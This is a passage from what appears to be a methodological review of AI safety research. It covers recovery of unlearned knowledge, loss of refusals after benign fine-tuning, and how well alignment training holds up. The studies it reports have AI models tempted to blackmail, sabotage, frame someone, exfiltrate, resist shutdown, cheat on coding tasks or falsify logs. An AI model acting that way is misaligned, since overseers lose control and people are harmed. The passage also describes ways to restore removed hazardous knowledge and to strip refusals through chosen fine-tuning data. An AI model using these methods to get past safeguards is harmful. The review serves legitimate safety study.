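Yoon and colleagues ran the equivalent control for their experiment, using a model trained on TOFU without the ten forgotten authors. After training on either relearning set, it produced 0% of the names at every measurement. The names that the unlearned model recovered must therefore have come from its own weights. This doesn't conflict with Feng and colleagues' result, because a shared pattern can help a model choose among four options but can't supply an exact full name.

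With all three models, researchers can correct the recovery rate. Let U, O and N be the scores of the unlearned, original and never-exposed models after the same later training. Then

knowledge recovered = (U − N) ÷ (O − N)

In an invented example, the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 60% and the never-exposed model 45%. Subtracting the never-exposed model's score from the other two gives 15 ÷ 35, or 43%, as the share of the knowledge that came back. Dividing 60 by 80 without this correction gives 75%.

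For most large models, there is no version that was never trained on the knowledge being removed. Retraining is expensive, and Qiu and colleagues point out that outside auditors can't see developers' training data. Feng and colleagues' choice of Phi-1.5 suggests that testing on facts that appeared after an existing model's release could be a partial substitute. That won't help with hazardous biology that has been in textbooks for decades.

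### Tests that add information

Fine-tuning is not the only kind of test that can add information. Łucki and colleagues also searched for a string of about 100 tokens that would bring out hazardous knowledge when they placed it before a question. Their best string raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculated how much such a string could carry. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens,

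capacity of the string = 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions = 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The string could in principle hold the answers, but this is only an upper limit. The search used six questions, which don't reveal the answers to more than a thousand others. Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that the risk exists, though under conditions that favour it. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the whole test until it had memorised it, used that copy to search for a string, and placed the string before questions to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although its weights hadn't changed.

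The result also depends on how researchers read the model's answer. The 53.9% figure comes from checking which letter, A to D, the model rates most probable. When Feng and colleagues had the same model answer in its own words, the string gave only 26.3%. Similarly, after fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by the probability of each option's text, and the difference was especially large after NPO. Relearning also needed fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' findings on wording. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much information each test may add and report results in several answer formats.

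These criticisms apply to some of the earlier results more than others. Deeb and Roger anticipated the problem by requiring that the retraining facts not help a model that had seen neither group of facts, and they checked this with randomly generated birthdays. Łucki and colleagues' ten examples of general biology could also teach a model little, although they scored answers by letter, and their result may not carry over to written answers. Results from studies with large relearning sets and word-overlap scores are more doubtful, and unrelated text appears to have the largest effect in those studies.

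### Methods that seem to last

If unlearning mainly suppresses a standard opening, as Yoon and colleagues propose, one remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set so that its examples have only the name in common. They had GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU questions in many forms and ran gradient ascent on those. After 50 or more unlearning updates, training on the full names of other authors no longer brought back any forgotten name, and supplying the opening of the answer stopped working too. The treated model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the retain set against 0.16 for ordinary unlearning.

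However, the relearning test was easier to pass this time. Rewriting the forget set lowered its similarity to the questions about other authors, which kept their standard wording, from 0.45 to 0.22. By the researchers' own account, this should make those questions less effective at restoring the removed knowledge. A harder test would use relearning questions written in the same varied styles. The researchers also tested the method only against similarly worded questions, not unrelated text, so we don't know whether generic training would undo it.

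Xu and colleagues did use unrelated text to test a combination of gradient ascent, retain-set training and WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. The percentages below are accuracies on the forget set, except in the last column, which shows the accuracy lost on the retain set during unlearning.

| Model | Original | After unlearning | After unrelated text | Cost on the retain set |
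|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 10.0 points |

Between 79% and 93% of the forgetting persisted. Unlike the collapsed model, these models still scored more than 50% on the retain set, so general damage can't explain most of the result. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". In a separate run with Yi-6B, training on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%, so related text may restore somewhat more of the forgotten knowledge than unrelated text does.

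They did not report retraining these models on part of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance with their other methods. The combination may therefore resemble the edit in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, which withstood training on background text but not on the secret itself. Withstanding training on unrelated text is a reasonable requirement for a model whose owner will fine-tune it for ordinary purposes, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist someone trying to recover the knowledge.

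The first row of the table below concerns the cause of forgetting, the next four concern whether unlearning lasts, and the last two concern the content of relearning text. In the middle four rows, the control text is the text used for the later training. None of those studies gave the original model the same training, so the table uses its ordinary score instead, which is probably a fair substitute when the knowledge came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's study is left out because its retraining data came from the forget set.

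| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gradient ascent, as the cause of forgetting | None | Forget-set accuracy: 79% before, 0% after; control absent | No such control |
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU, NPO and DPO | 1,000 retain-set examples | Original 64%; treated 28–30%, then full recovery | Does not hold |
| Xu and colleagues | Gradient ascent | Unrelated text, as much as the forget set | Original 79%; treated 0%, then 66% | Partly holds |
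| Xu and colleagues | Gradient ascent with retain-set training and WAGLE | Unrelated text | Yi-6B: original 79%; treated 28%, then 32% | Holds |
| Yoon and colleagues | Unlearning with reworded questions | None | No names returned after similarly worded questions; control absent | No such control |
| Hu and colleagues, rerun by Yoon and colleagues | Relearning on text about the forgotten topic | Lorem ipsum | Average overlap in the original study: treated 0.35, control 0.21; with equal updates, about the same on Harry Potter | Partly holds |
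| Yoon and colleagues | Relearning on similarly worded questions | Other questions about the forgotten authors | Names recovered: treated 70%, control 0% | Holds |

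## Loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data, the model often begins to comply with dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse. This may be washout, since the model learned to refuse through fine-tuning and further fine-tuning on any data could weaken what it learned. Researchers may instead conclude that the particular dataset damages safety.

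### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through popular harmless datasets. Dolly, like Alpaca, contains general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

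| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Five epochs of fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses far more, to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

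The same model has different starting rates in the table because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases. They suggested that the models had forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Their experiment could not separate these explanations and had no attribution control.

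### Different data, same training

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models the same LoRA training, 200 steps on 1,600 examples, with each of five harmless datasets and three random seeds. The datasets were Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which consist of instructions; GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

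Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 34–59% after training on instruction datasets, but only 0.3–1.4% after training on GSM8K or MedQA. Averaged over seeds, training on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, raised compliance 46 points above the original model (the total effect) and 47 points above the GSM8K control (the specific effect). The runs used the same number of examples but not the same number of tokens, though a difference in length seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

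GSM8K isn't always harmless, though. Fine-tuning on it raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that it also weakened the safety of Llama 2 and Mistral models. A control text that is neutral for one model may therefore not be neutral for another.

Results also vary by chance. Three Alpaca runs on Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in their random seed ended at 34%, 47% and 59%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports harmfulness scores from 73% to 82% across five identical runs of a small Llama model on Dolly. With one run per dataset, a ten-point difference between datasets may be due to chance.

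The choice of examples within a dataset can matter as much as the choice of dataset. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) introduced a way to select harmless examples that affect a model's weights much as harmful ones do. According to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), over 70% of harmful requests succeeded after training on 100 selected examples, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones. The random set is a very good control because it comes from the same source and is the same size. Selection can also make models safer. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless examples by risk, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left models safer than before fine-tuning.

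### Which content does the damage?

The dangerous examples in the 2024 study were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. But fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems, was mostly harmless, so "maths" is evidently too broad a category to predict the loss of refusals.

Fine-tuning on instruction-style data is the most common cause of weakened refusals, but it doesn't always weaken them. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, an instruction dataset. The model then gave unsafe answers to 0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 16% after training on a similar number of examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset. The ORCA-trained model also followed ordinary instructions better.

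ORCA resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than Dolly did, which might have helped preserve refusals. But *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that harmfulness was up to 10.33 points higher when a model's safety training resembled its later fine-tuning data. Similarity alone therefore doesn't seem to reliably predict whether refusals will survive fine-tuning.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone was enough to make a model less safe. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the model's own, generated before training. Safety fell much less than with the original answers, and with Dolly's questions it rose slightly after one epoch. They concluded that the new content caused most of the damage. However, training on a model's own answers usually changes it very little, so the experiment can't show whether other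 new text would have caused as much damage as Alpaca. The GSM8K results are better evidence for this because the models had not written that text.

Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version. At the last token before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others.

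Part of this shrinkage is generic, since a second probe, for the length of the request, also lost some separation just before the answer, even in models whose refusals were intact. But only the harmfulness probe's separation closely tracked how much refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed refusals without erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that they depend on, although probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect.

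The loss of refusals could plausibly occur at the start of the answer. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, changing an early word usually affects alignment more than changing a later one, because more of the possible answers share the early word.

### Same data, different training

Kim, Kwak and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined before each update. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, better settings cut unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62%, a relative drop of about 70%.

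Gentler settings might have reduced unsafe answers only because the model learned less. The researchers therefore trained the gentler runs for more epochs and compared scores on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. The scores were similar. In one comparison, a lower learning rate reduced unsafe answers from 15.56% to 8.56% without lowering the MT-Bench score. The researchers counted an answer as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. This measure is crude, but it was the same in all runs.

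Qi and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54–84% of harmful requests after full-weight training on instructions and 34–59% after LoRA training, although the learning rates differed.

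ORCA caused no loss even under the harsh settings, so those settings were not sufficient to cause damage. ORCA would probably have been harmless under the gentler settings too, in which case Dolly's specific effect was about 16 points under the harsh settings and 5 under the gentler ones. Content would then account for essentially all of the loss in both cases, while the settings determined its size. The damage therefore can't be divided into 70% from settings and 30% from content, and no single figure for a dataset's effect on safety holds for every training recipe.

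### Safety scores need capability scores

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings as a customer would, by how well the model learns its task. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets and measured harmfulness after each epoch with Llama Guard, a model that labels unsafe answers.

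On the datasets with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. Researchers who stopped training early could therefore measure a loss of safety that the finished model wouldn't have. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 3.6–7.8% of the time, depending on the dataset, when it was most accurate.

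Some apparent losses of safety were really losses of ability. The smaller Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27% to 49% after training on ARC, a set of school science questions that the model answers with a single letter. But models trained on ARC often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe even though they gave no harmful help. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their judge a separate label for incoherent text and counting only replies that attempted to fulfil the request.

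Researchers who choose training settings based on capability still have to choose a safety test, and different tests can give conflicting results. After training on GSM8K, the Llama model was less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness score from Llama Guard fell while its compliance, as scored by a different judge, rose. These two measures can differ because a model can comply with a request and still give a safe answer.

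### Good advice in the wrong context

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) provides particularly clear evidence that the content of fine-tuning data can matter. Its training examples were appropriate in their own context but would be wrong in another. For instance, selecting animals by sex is sensible when breeding livestock, but selecting people by gender is not sensible when hiring. Preserving research data is good practice, but keeping an app's user data may violate privacy. A third dataset described dangerous acts in factual contexts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test asked for advice about human safety.

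The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models on about 1,000 examples from each dataset. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on the gender questions and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on the privacy questions. This differs from emergent misalignment because the training answers were not bad and the effect was mostly limited to the related subject.

Every model was also tested with the tests for the other two datasets. This provides an attribution control with the same format and nearly the same number of examples. The misalignment rates below are averages over the four models.

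| Test | Before training | After the other two datasets | After the related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% |
| Privacy | 1.5% | 6.4% | 21.7% |
| Physical safety | 15.0% | 10.7% | 23.5% |

The specific effects are about 37, 15 and 13 points. On physical safety, a before-and-after comparison shows an increase of only 8.5 points, because unrelated training made the models safer. On privacy, about a quarter of the increase was a generic effect of fine-tuning.

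These datasets were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Mixing in up to four times as much general safety data did not reliably help, but mixing in good answers on the test's own subject did. The problem barely showed up on general safety tests, so a dataset can pass them and still cause this kind of harm.

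### Do defences protect refusals or limit learning?

A defence can preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning anything. To rule this out, researchers need to give an undefended copy the same training and compare both copies on the new task.

SafeLoRA satisfies the first requirement by design. It starts with an ordinary LoRA model and adjusts the update to fit the directions in which the aligned and base models' weights differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, selecting among different settings and epochs.

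| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version kept only about a sixth of what the model had learned, but the most accurate version kept nearly all of it. That version still gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA, so its defence did more than limit learning.

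That result does not hold everywhere. When we compare the most accurate version of each method, SafeLoRA gives fewer harmful answers in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, about the same number in 2, and more in 4. The largest improvements are on ARC, where one-letter replies distort the scores. Comparing the safest SafeLoRA version with the most accurate ordinary one would unfairly favor SafeLoRA, because only its version would be selected for safety.

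Kim, Kwak and colleagues' defence averages the weights over the course of training:

average after step t = η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original model's weights. If η is 0.99, those weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. In a short run, averaging therefore partly reverses the fine-tuning, so it is essential to check task performance. The researchers report about 2.7% unsafe answers on Dolly, with instruction following preserved.

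A defence might also protect refusals without constraining the rest of the answer. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) found that safety declined as the first few tokens of a model's answers drifted from the original model's. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the change occurs just before the answer starts.

Defences that receive the same fine-tuning can still differ in total training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) gave every defence 20 epochs on 1,000 task examples, but its settings for two of them, Vaccine and Booster, also include 20 epochs of alignment training on 5,000 safety examples. Isolating what those methods add would require comparing them with an undefended model given ordinary training on the same safety examples.

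*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used a different kind of control to test a defence that freezes some of a model's layers during fine-tuning. The control froze an equally large block of layers at the other end of the network, which limits learning in a similar way. The defence kept refusals near their original level in two models and partly preserved them in two more. In a Yi model, the control also prevented the loss of refusals, so that result doesn't show that the choice of layers mattered.

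*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured safety and capability throughout deliberately harmful fine-tuning. One published defence scored high on safety largely because the model had lost most of its capability.

### The control for an unsafe dataset

Someone who wants to know whether one fine-tuned model is safe to release can test that model without a control. The broader claim that a dataset is unsafe requires a control, which is a copy of the same starting model trained on other harmless text. Both copies need the same number of training tokens, the same system prompt, and settings that let them learn their tasks. The best control text for isolating the effect of the answers has the same questions but different answers. Training on the model's own answers is a useful additional control, but it changes the model too little to be the only one.

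The comparison also needs several seeds and more than one learning rate, since either can considerably change how often the model stops refusing. Because even GSM8K weakened refusals in some models, at least two control datasets would be safer than one.

In the table's first six rows, the intervention is the dataset that supposedly causes the damage. The last two rows test defences, so their controls are an undefended model trained on the same text and a model with a different but equally large part frozen. Cao and colleagues' result is marked "holds" despite the exception in OLMo, because OLMo's refusals still survived fine-tuning on MedQA.

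| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Alpaca | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 5.5% harmful before, 31.8% after; control absent | No such control |
| Cao and colleagues | Alpaca | GSM8K and MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.7%: treated 34–59%, control 0.3–1.4% | Holds |
| *What is in Your Safe Data?* | 100 selected harmless examples | 100 random examples | Harmful requests that succeeded: treated over 70%, control 13% | Holds |
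| Fraser and colleagues | Original answers in Alpaca and Dolly | The model's own answers to the same questions | Harmfulness rose substantially in the treated arm and much less in the control | Holds |
| Kim, Kwak and colleagues | Dolly | A similar number of ORCA examples | Unsafe answers: treated 16%, control 0% | Holds |
| Bakman and colleagues | Good answers from a related context | The other two datasets | Gender questions, from 2%: treated 40%, control 3% | Holds |
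| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | SafeLoRA | The same text with ordinary LoRA | Fewer harmful answers than control in 10 of 16 cases, more in four | Partly holds |
| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | Freezing selected layers | The same text with an equal freeze elsewhere | Refusals preserved in two models and partly in two more; control also preserved them in Yi | Partly holds |

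## Added alignment training: whether content matters and whether it lasts

Alignment training can teach more than refusals. In 2026, several groups tried to give models a broadly good character by training them on documents about well-behaved AIs, or on answers that explain why some actions are better than others. Any improvement might come from the extra training rather than its content, and later training might wash it out.

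### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

Pretraining text contains many accounts of AIs that deceive or attack people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, a stage before fine-tuning that uses longer and better text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most material about AI. The other two were also trained on documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs took the aligned action in the documents for one model and the misaligned action in those for the other.

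Each test question put the model in a scenario, such as designing its own successor, and asked it to choose between two actions. The researchers had written documents to match some of the questions but not others. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
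| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model is close to an attribution control, because it trained on 99% as much text and little of it was about AI. Adding another 1% of web pages is unlikely to have cut its rate from 45% to 9%. The style of machine-written documents can't explain the drop either, because the documents about misaligned AIs had the same style and didn't lower the rate. The AIs' behavior in the documents must therefore have mattered, although each model was trained only once.

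General praise of AI reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas did. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues replaced those documents in midtraining with a similar share of fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories may have been too different from the test, or too much of their text may have been plot.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included some safety data. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so some of the benefit may come from training on documents about AI dilemmas, whichever way they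 end.

### OpenAI's three arms

A larger experiment from March 2026 gave a similar result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and the third skipped this step. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

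On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies trained on aligned documents finished best and those trained on misaligned documents finished worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests that resembled the documents less. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, and the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the copy trained without documents on all seven. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether it cheats, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly, and their ranking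 varied by test. The copy trained on aligned documents, for example, scored best on falsifying logs but worst on verifying a long document.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This explanation depends on the documents' topic, but the experiment can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of extra training. No copy trained on documents unrelated to AI, and the copy without documents trained on 340 million fewer tokens. A fourth copy, trained on the same amount of machine-written news and fiction about farming, could have helped separate the two effects. If it had also beaten the copy without documents, salience wouldn't be needed to explain the improvement.

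The comparison between aligned and misaligned documents is much sounder, because the two sets match in topic, style and amount. It showed little consistent difference beyond Tice and colleagues' questions. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### A reason or any sentence at all

De la Fuente and Conmy did include this kind of arm in their small experiment on boxed answers. With a neutral sentence, the habit of boxing answers spread to 62.5% of answers outside maths, compared with 94.5% with a sentence that stated the rule.

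Once the model has written the rule that it always boxes its answers, it tends to box them, and supplying the rule at test time makes boxing more likely. The rule still worked when it appeared later in the training answers instead of always coming first. Boxing reached 97.4% even when the researchers excluded the box itself from the training signal, so the model needed no practice in producing boxes.

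The neutral sentence's result is harder to explain. The sentence may give every answer the same opening, and the box may then follow as it did in the maths examples. In the unlearning experiments, forgotten names came back in a similar way when researchers supplied the usual opening of the answer. This explanation is only a guess. A second neutral sentence gave 44.5%, while others gave less than 25%.

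For two richer traits, concern for animal welfare and a wish to avoid shutdown, the researchers used a closer control. They took answers that gave reasons specific to the trait, kept the practical advice, and replaced the reasons with ordinary ones. Models trained on the original answers showed both traits more strongly in new situations than models trained on the edited ones. The edited shutdown answers still warned that shutting the model down would lose useful work, so that comparison may understate how much the reasons mattered.

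### Teaching Claude Why

These small experiments imitate *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model gave in 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate dropped to about 3%.

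Another dataset worked as well with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on the finished data brought the misalignment rate to about 1%, but without the rewriting it was 19%. With the unrewritten answers as the control,

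total effect = 22 − 1 = 21 points

generic effect = 22 − 19 = 3 points

specific effect = 19 − 1 = 18 points

The control is also ethical advice, so "generic" here includes whatever a less careful version of that advice teaches. The 18-point difference is therefore a strict estimate of what the rewriting added. Generic washout would have affected both versions.

Kutasov and colleagues' document experiments had no comparable control, because they included no arm trained on unrelated documents. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and then on ordinary chat. Its blackmail rate was 19%, against 65% for a baseline that skipped the documents. The rate kept falling as they added documents, up to about 350 million tokens, but more documents also mean more training, so the trend doesn't show whether the content caused the drop. The researchers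 say they aren't sure what the stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

### Consistency training without the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin did include a control for extra training in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). Language models often change a correct answer if the prompt contains a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the cue. The researchers tested four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

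Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model on questions that contain a cue, using the answers it gave without the cue as targets. General instruction data make up half of the training data. The control uses the same answers and instruction data without the cues. The table gives the share of questions on which a cue toward a wrong answer changed a correct answer. "Other cues" are five types that did not appear in training.

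| Model and cue | Original | Control | BCT | Generic effect | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained cue | 49.0% | 23.7% | 11.6% | 25.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemma, other cues | 54.6% | 57.4% | 42.1% | −2.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama, trained cue | 55.5% | 59.2% | 35.0% | −3.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama, other cues | 42.1% | 54.5% | 42.1% | −12.4 | 12.4 |

Control training without cues accounted for two thirds of BCT's apparent success on the trained cue in Gemma. In Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more often, so a before-and-after comparison understates BCT's effect. The control suggests that BCT also prevented a rise of about 12 points on other cues (last row), where the before-and-after comparison shows no effect. This result is less certain than the others because Llama often answered one type of cue with a list that was hard to score.

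The control text consisted partly of the same multiple-choice questions, which may explain the large generic effect in Gemma. When Gupta and colleagues trained the original Gemma on general instructions alone, it followed cues more often. Practice in answering the questions without cues is therefore a better explanation for the control's improvement than fine-tuning itself.

A specific effect can also be less useful than it looks. After consistency training, the models ignored correct cues about as much as wrong ones, because they had learned to give cues less weight but not to tell which ones were correct.

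### Washing out a philosophy of impermanence

De la Fuente and Conmy tested durability on the two Qwen3-32B models that had learned a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less likely to act badly to preserve itself. One had received only SFT, while the other had first been trained on documents about its intended values, a step called Model-Spec Midtraining.

The misbehaviour rate in this test is the average of the murder and exfiltration rates. The original Qwen misbehaved 40% to 46% of the time, depending on the session, and scored about 70% on the GPQA science questions. In a session that tested both released versions, the SFT-only model misbehaved 12.3% of the time and scored 46.0% on GPQA. The midtrained model misbehaved 4.3% of the time and scored 56.6%.

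The researchers then trained both versions on generic instructions, using answers written by Qwen itself to avoid damaging its abilities. GPQA scores recovered, but the SFT-only model lost up to 88% of its improvement and the midtrained model up to 39%. At those maximum losses, a 30-point improvement would shrink to about 4 points in the SFT-only model and 18 in the midtrained model.

The researchers did not report giving the original Qwen the same training, so we can't apply the usual correction. The correction would probably be small, because training a model on its own answers changes it very little. But training on the original Qwen's answers may also pull the aligned versions back towards the original, as GPT-4o's answers may have done in reversing emergent misalignment. Unrelated text by another author might have washed out less of the good behaviour.

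It isn't clear why the midtrained model held up better. Its training included more alignment data, which would fit Ji and colleagues' argument that small amounts of training are easily undone. The documents may also have taught values that apply more widely than those taught by example answers. No version was trained on unrelated documents before the SFT, so any extra training could also be responsible.

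The order of training had a larger effect than midtraining did. Another experiment mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers with 9,963 of Claude's from the start. Averaged over three runs, misbehaviour was 4.0% and GPQA accuracy was 68.7%. In an earlier run that added Qwen's answers only after the alignment training, GPQA accuracy recovered to 71.2%, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, about the original model's rate. Rehearsal would explain the difference, since the model kept practising the good behaviour throughout the mixed training. The mixed result also rules out the possibility that the model behaved well only because the training had damaged it.

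Further comparisons agree only partly with the research on backdoors. Continuing to train the same LoRA adapter eroded the good behaviour more than training a new adapter or all the weights, which matches the results for the fifteen backdoors. But behaviour installed with LoRA lasted about as long as behaviour installed with full-weight training, whereas full-weight backdoors were much sturdier than LoRA ones. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, and the measurements are noisy. One gap of 8.3 points between two methods shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested both in the same session.

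### Effects that began in pretraining

Tice and colleagues found almost no washout. After post-training, they trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and each model's rate of misaligned choices changed little. The ordinary model had the same later training, so this test includes the comparison that the Qwen test lacks.

Documents spread through all of pretraining may have a deeper effect than a short round of SFT. The models had also seen the multiple-choice questions before, so that part of the later training may have changed the models less than its size suggests. Choosing between two printed options is also a much simpler test than acting in a simulated scenario.

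A comparison of training stages gives some support to the idea that recent effects are more fragile. One model was trained on the documents about aligned AIs only in a short final round of training. Its rate of misaligned choices rose from 0.9% before post-training to 15.2% afterwards. The rate for the model trained on them throughout rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. The late documents had a larger effect at first but lost more of it. Recency is not the only possible reason, because there were also about a tenth as many late documents, and the post-training included safety data.

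Alignment that survives harmless training doesn't protect a model against harmful training. All four models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether their improvements would last. They gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, including a baseline that had not been trained on the documents. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents had also encouraged, so the test doesn't show whether the effect would survive unrelated training.

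### Subtracting the original model's own change

Gupta and colleagues ran a durability test that included every part of the correction. They fine-tuned the models from all four kinds of consistency training for 125 steps on harmless instruction data, and they fine-tuned the original models on the same data. The four kinds were BCT; ACT, which matches the model's internal activations with and without the cue; AttCT, which matches its attention patterns; and RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the cued answer.

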